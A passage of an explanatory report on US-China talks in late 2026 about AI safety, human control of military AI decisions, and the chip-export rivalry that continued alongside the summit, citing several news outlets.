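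In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the talks to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September, when Trump agreed to the warning channel, he had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

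Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also ruled out autonomous AI for major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, however, reports only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more decisions, and it is harder to check because a software update could let a drone fire without waiting for a human.

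BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The known agreements fit the idea that rivals can bargain most easily over shared dangers. They don't limit how fast either country develops AI or stop either from competing for influence in other areas.

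That competition continued during the summit. The new American rule barring Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* also reports that Trump suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. China would get better chips than it can buy now, but the United States would keep its lead.

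Some analysts think Beijing is only playing for time. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University says Xi's goal was to keep talking and drag things out. An advocate of racing could take this as a sign that China wouldn't match American restraint. But the talks haven't tested this, because Washington has offered very little restraint for China to match.

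The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A serious agreement on the pace of AI would have to cover chips, which largely determine how fast each country can develop it. Trump didn't mention chips in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, and they don't appear in China's official account of the meeting.
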